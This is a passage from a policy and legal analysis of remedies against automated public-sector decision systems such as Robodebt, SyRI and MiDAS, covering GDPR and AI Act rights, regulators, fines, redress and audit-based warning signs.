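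For decisions by the state, the right has three weaknesses. First, it depends on Article 22, so an agency that can show meaningful human involvement need not give this kind of explanation. Second, Article 23 lets national law restrict access for important public purposes, including taxation and social security, and governments often say that fraudsters would exploit the details. Third, the answer may come too late. The GDPR allows a month to reply, plus two more for complex requests, while a Dutch parent has six weeks to object to a decision. She can object first and add her reasons later, but only if she knows she can. Agencies also miss the deadlines. In September 2025 the Danish data protection authority seriously criticised the country's tax administration for how long it took to handle access requests, as Goldschmieding (2026) reports in *Nytt om personvern*.

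### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the first of these gaps. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

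The law firm Clyde & Co points out in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) that Article 86 does not require the decision to be "solely" automated. A claimant could therefore ask what part a fraud score played even if an official had carefully reviewed her file. She would ask the agency that made the decision, not the company that sold it the score. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives her the same right.

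It would not have helped anyone with a Robodebt debt, because averaging income is not AI. It is also of little use to someone a model selects for an investigation that ends without a decision, because the agency may have nothing to explain.

It is unclear when people will be able to rely on Article 86. Clyde & Co gave its start date as 2 August 2026, but wrote before legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. Even if Article 86 kept its original date, an agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

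### Public registers

A register lets people look up a government's systems without asking each agency. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and the UK expects its central departments to publish standard records of their algorithmic tools. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, public bodies will also have to record their use of high-risk AI in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control will be in a non-public section.

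Agencies write their own register entries and usually decide which systems to include. An EU database limited to high-risk AI would leave out Robodebt and BOSCO, because they applied written rules. French law is broader, requiring larger administrations to publish the rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions. But an agency can still argue that a score used only to select people for checks is not "behind" any decision.

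An entry can also be accurate but too vague to be useful. For example, "Compares income reported by recipients with tax data" describes Robodebt correctly but doesn't show how it calculated debts. A better test is whether a welfare lawyer could use the entry to work out one claimant's result by hand. That is impossible for a learned model, but the agency could list the variables and publish how often the model selects people from different groups. This would take an official a few days and would have exposed the citizenship indicator in the Dutch model.

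### Complaints and collective actions

Someone who suspects a breach of the GDPR can complain to a data protection authority, sue the agency, or do both. She can also take the authority to court if it has not told her about the progress of her complaint within three months. These remedies are slow. OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, complained in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023.

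Compensation is rarely large enough to make an individual lawsuit worthwhile. In August 2025 a Danish court awarded a citizen 2,500 kroner, about €335, after Hillerød municipality mistakenly shared health information with a third party, who then used it in a family law case. That sum would cover only an hour or two of a lawyer's time. Goldschmieding expected the Supreme Court's review of the award to settle how Danish courts treat such claims.

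Organisations can spread the work of gathering evidence over many people. The Austrian privacy group noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to examine the credit agency CRIF, according to the German blog datenschutz-notizen. The replies contained more than 40,000 records of enquiries and over 28,000 scores that CRIF had passed on, about 11 scores per person. Based on the replies, noyb argued that people could not trace where much of the data came from and that CRIF's explanations of the scoring were often inadequate.

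The same method would work for benefit decisions. A single claimant with a strange debt cannot see a pattern, but a welfare charity with 200 debt letters would probably have noticed that the agency had divided a yearly figure by 26 in every one. The method needs nothing from the agency except the replies that the law already requires.

Suing as a group is harder when the defendant is the state. The EU's directive on representative actions covers the GDPR, but only against traders, so it can't be used against a benefits office exercising official powers. Organisations have to rely on national law instead, as those that challenged SyRI and France's family benefits score did. They can sue before anyone loses money, which is a great advantage. Australia's Robodebt class actions recovered far more money, but only years after the harm, and the appeal's funder alone received A$35 million.

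### What ombudsmen and data protection authorities have done

An ombudsman can investigate without a complaint from anyone affected. In August 2026, the Danish ombudsman began asking selected municipalities about chatbots, voicebots and tools that support case processing (Danish Ombudsman, *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities' use of AI for case processing*, 2026). Asking early is sensible because agencies can change a system more easily before they have built their work around it. But ombudsmen mostly make recommendations rather than binding orders. When Australia's ombudsman recommended that the health department let officials override its aged-care tool, the department only "noted" the advice.

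Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need, inspect premises, and order an organisation to change or stop its processing. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not have to use these powers if further action is unnecessary, for example because the organisation has already put things right.

Recent cases on Article 22 have mostly concerned credit. A consumer in Austria applied online for a contract with an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The company confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. In September 2025 it held that KSV1870, the credit agency that supplied the score, had itself made an automated decision without a valid exception. datenschutz-notizen reports that the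 authority accepted the energy supplier's own automated screening as necessary for a contract but reprimanded the company for telling the customer too little.

The order shows that SCHUFA reaches far, but the remedy is narrow. The order forbids KSV1870 to calculate scores for automated decisions from the complainant's data without their consent. Other customers in the same position may have to file their own complaints, or hope that KSV1870 changes its practice for everyone.

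In the same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain its automated rejections to credit card applicants who asked about them. The company's algorithms had rejected people with good credit without any human involvement, but the fine was not for the automation. According to Clyde & Co, it would have been higher if the company had not cooperated.

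Private companies feature so heavily partly because credit refusals are common and easy to recognise, and groups such as noyb have made them a priority. Parliaments also often pass laws authorising agencies' systems, but not lenders'. Article 22 may simply be a small part of regulators' work. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of supervising AI, has about seven pages on the legal basis for using data and one on automated decisions.

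Public bodies also face enforcement. The Austrian authority banned the AMAS job-seeker algorithm before the employment service could make it mandatory, and the Dutch authority fined the finance ministry. In November 2026 the Danish authority was examining how two public bodies use AI, with questions about data protection and employees' rights (Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup*, 2026). Støyva (2026), in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*, reported that an oversight body had shut down an AI system at PET, Denmark's police intelligence service, after security problems were discovered.

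### The new AI Act authorities

Each member state also has to name authorities to enforce the AI Act. Denmark acted early on the Act's bans and split their enforcement between agencies. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces the bans on manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, facial scraping and emotion recognition, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The data protection authority enforces the bans on crime prediction and biometric sorting, and the courts' administration also has a role.

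If a Danish benefits office scored claimants on their social behaviour, the agency investigating it would be the one that also runs the state's digital identity system and official mailbox. That agency would understand the technology, but it would be investigating another public body, possibly one that uses its services. The AI Act requires these authorities to act independently and impartially. The GDPR sets a stricter standard for data protection authorities, "complete independence", which seems the right one for investigating social scoring by the state.

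In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices. The targets included the telemarketing industry, and the announcement describes the Act as a law on how companies may use AI. Italy's data protection authority had also started with a company. In May it warned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, about a plug-in that analyses workplace chat messages to infer employees' stress. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) calls the warning one of the first European actions to invoke both the GDPR and the AI Act, and notes that Myndoor was not fined.

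The Act's rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, but Denmark had not named an authority to enforce them because the bill lapsed when the country held an election in March. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, said that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain (B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). If a country has no authority in place for the high-risk rules in December 2027, people refused a benefit there will have new rights but no authority to complain to.

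### Fines, orders and personal liability

Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators may fine public authorities, and how much. The Netherlands allows such fines, Ireland caps them at €1 million, and Germany and Austria generally do not allow them. Hamburg's regulator, which fined a finance company nearly half a million euros for evasive replies, generally could not have fined a benefits office for the same conduct.

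The AI Act similarly lets member states decide how far fines apply to their own authorities (Article 99(8)), so a state could set a very low maximum. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the EU's own institutions, the maximum is €1.5 million.

The argument for exempting public bodies from fines is that a fine moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another and might reduce the budget for paying benefits. This is a fair objection to large fines, but the amount matters less than the official finding of guilt, which newspapers report and ministers have to answer for. The Dutch finance ministry's fines came to €6.45 million, while the minimum compensation for the benefits scandal has cost about €1.2 billion, nearly 190 times as much. If the compensation bill did not deter officials, doubling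 the fines would not have deterred them.

An order to stop using a system does more for people it has not yet harmed, and Article 83(7) expressly preserves regulators' power to issue one. The Austrian authority used this power against AMAS five months before mandatory use was due to start. But an agency can appeal, and the employment service won its first appeal within four months. During an appeal, the order protects people only if the court lets it stand. Regulators also hesitate to stop a system that approves payments as well as refusing them, so the most practical order is often a partial one that lets approvals continue and sends every refusal to an official.

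Invalidity works without a regulator. If a decision is void because the agency broke the rules, the person owes nothing and the agency has to start again, which gives officials a strong reason to follow procedure. Disappointingly, Australia's NDIS law expressly keeps decisions valid when the agency neglects its main safeguards. Invalidity can, however, harm people when the decision is in their favour, since a missing line in a notice could cancel a disabled person's support. A sensible law would therefore let only the person affected rely on the defect.

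Of the enforcement options, making officials personally liable has achieved the least. The parties settled the misfeasance claim over Robodebt before any court ruled on it. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times over the scheme, but it could sanction only those still in the service. Personal liability also tends to fall on whoever signed the file, unless a claimant can prove what senior people knew. In Australia, that proof emerged only because a royal commission could compel documents.

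### How long it took to stop four systems

| System | Launch | First credible warning | Halt | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015, as a pilot | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | The government conceded a court case |
| Dutch risk model, use of citizenship | 2013 | April 2017, a tip to the data protection authority | October 2018 | Retraining showed that the indicator no longer helped |
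| SyRI | September 2014 | 2014, the data protection authority's comments on the draft rules | February 2020 | A court judgment |
| MiDAS, findings without staff | October 2013 | April 2015, a lawsuit in federal court | August 2015 | The agency stopped after claimants had sued |

The dates of the warnings are partly a matter of judgement. Claimants in Michigan surely complained before anyone sued, and the first tip about the Dutch tax administration concerned nationality in general, not the model. But most corrections to the dates would not change the order of events. Experts criticised two of the four systems before launch, and both systems then ran for more than four years.

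No ombudsman or data protection authority stopped any of these systems. The Dutch data protection authority was still investigating when the department, for technical reasons, stopped using citizenship as a factor, and it published its report 21 months later. Courts were more effective, although in the Robodebt case the government's lawyers conceded before a judge had to rule.

The longer governments took to stop these systems, the more people were harmed. Robodebt created false debts for about 433,000 people in 52 months, an average of 8,300 a month. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected income averaging about 29 times. If the government had stopped then, about 250,000 people would not have received a demand, assuming new cases arrived at the average rate. Michigan's computer system made roughly 1,550 false findings of fraud a month without human involvement, so even the quickest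 halt in the table came after tens of thousands of people had been accused.

### Putting things right

The cheapest repair is to wait until a dispute is settled before collecting the debt. German law generally suspends an official decision as soon as the person objects, with exceptions that include taxes and other public charges. The GDPR offers weaker protection. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of her data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, but an agency could argue that it needs the data for a legal claim or an important public interest, both of which the article allows.

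Some people would object just to delay payment, as governments worry, but this would cost the state little. At 5% interest, waiting six months for an average Robodebt debt of A$4,100 costs about A$100. Wrongly taking that debt from someone on benefits can cause them to lose their tenancy.

Next, the agency has to find everyone else affected by the same error. A program's errors are easier to trace than an official's, which may leave no sign in other files, because the program applies the same rule to everyone and a decent log records which version handled each case. Michigan eventually reviewed more than 62,000 fraud findings. Australia's tribunal could not order a similar review, so the department could lose case after case without changing what it did.

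A simple rule would have closed this gap. When a tribunal rejected a method of calculation, the agency would have had to either appeal within a fixed period or stop using the method and reopen every decision based on it. This would have stopped the agency from avoiding a binding ruling by accepting each defeat without appealing. Some tribunal members will get the law wrong, and agencies would have to appeal more often, but that is reasonable because an appeal settles the question for everyone.

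Governments should pay refunds without waiting for people to ask for them. By November 2020, six months after agreeing to return the money it had collected on averaged debts, the Australian government had refunded 94% of it. The second Robodebt settlement required people to register, and the number who did was 29% of the number who had received unlawful debts. The two figures are not quite comparable, since not everyone qualified for the second payment, but the gap mostly reflects the difference between paying people directly into known bank accounts and requiring them to register first.

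Automatic repair works for sums that the agency itself recorded, but somebody has to assess a lost home or a breakdown case by case. The Dutch government tried to avoid some of that work by paying every recognised parent at least €30,000. If the officials who spoke to NRC are right, it paid many people who did not qualify, while parents it had wronged waited longer. Paying back the recorded debt at once and assessing further harm separately would probably have served them better.

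### Warning signs an outsider could measure

All four systems in the table produced figures that could have exposed them, if anyone had been obliged to publish them.

| Sign | Cost of measuring it | How an agency could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appeals that people win | Very low, since tribunals record results | Concede strong cases early so that they do not count |
| Share of debts or refusals issued after no reply | Very low | Count any contact as a reply |
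| Override rate | Low, if the software logs changes | Tell reviewers to change trivial details |
| Error rate in a random sample of decisions | About an hour a file | Choose the files, or judge them by the same wrong rule |

The success rate of appeals depends on which cases are counted. In the reviews of Australia's aged-care assessments, 24% of all requests led to a change, but 59% of decided ones did, because many people withdrew their requests or had no standing to make one. A law should therefore require agencies to report the number of cases in every category, including those in which the agency gave way before a hearing. People who appeal are not typical, so a high success rate does not mean that most decisions are wrong. A sudden rise in the success rate after a new system starts is more informative than its level.

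Robodebt and MiDAS both treated a missing reply as proof, so the earliest sign of trouble would have been the share of decisions made without a reply from the person affected. If half of all debts rest only on an unanswered letter, something is wrong with the letters or the rule, and an agency can know this within weeks of starting.

A random sample gives the best evidence of how often decisions are wrong. An outside auditor could examine 100 randomly chosen adverse decisions every three months and raise an alarm if 10 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, chance alone would trigger an alarm in about 3% of audits, or roughly once in nine years. If the true rate is 20%, the auditor would miss the problem about once in 400 audits. If each file takes an hour to review, the audits would take 400 hours a year, a quarter of one person's working time.

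The auditor must compare each decision with the statute and the evidence, not with the department's instructions. Robodebt would have passed an internal audit because its calculations followed the department's rule. The auditor must also choose which files to check. An alarm must lead to action, such as a pause on new debts and refusals until the agency finds the cause. A false alarm would then delay some lawful recoveries by a few weeks.

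In Michigan, 100 files from the automated system's first three months would have contained about 85 false accusations. If the state had paused the system at the start of 2014, it would have prevented about 19 months of automated findings, which wrongly accused some 29,000 people of fraud.
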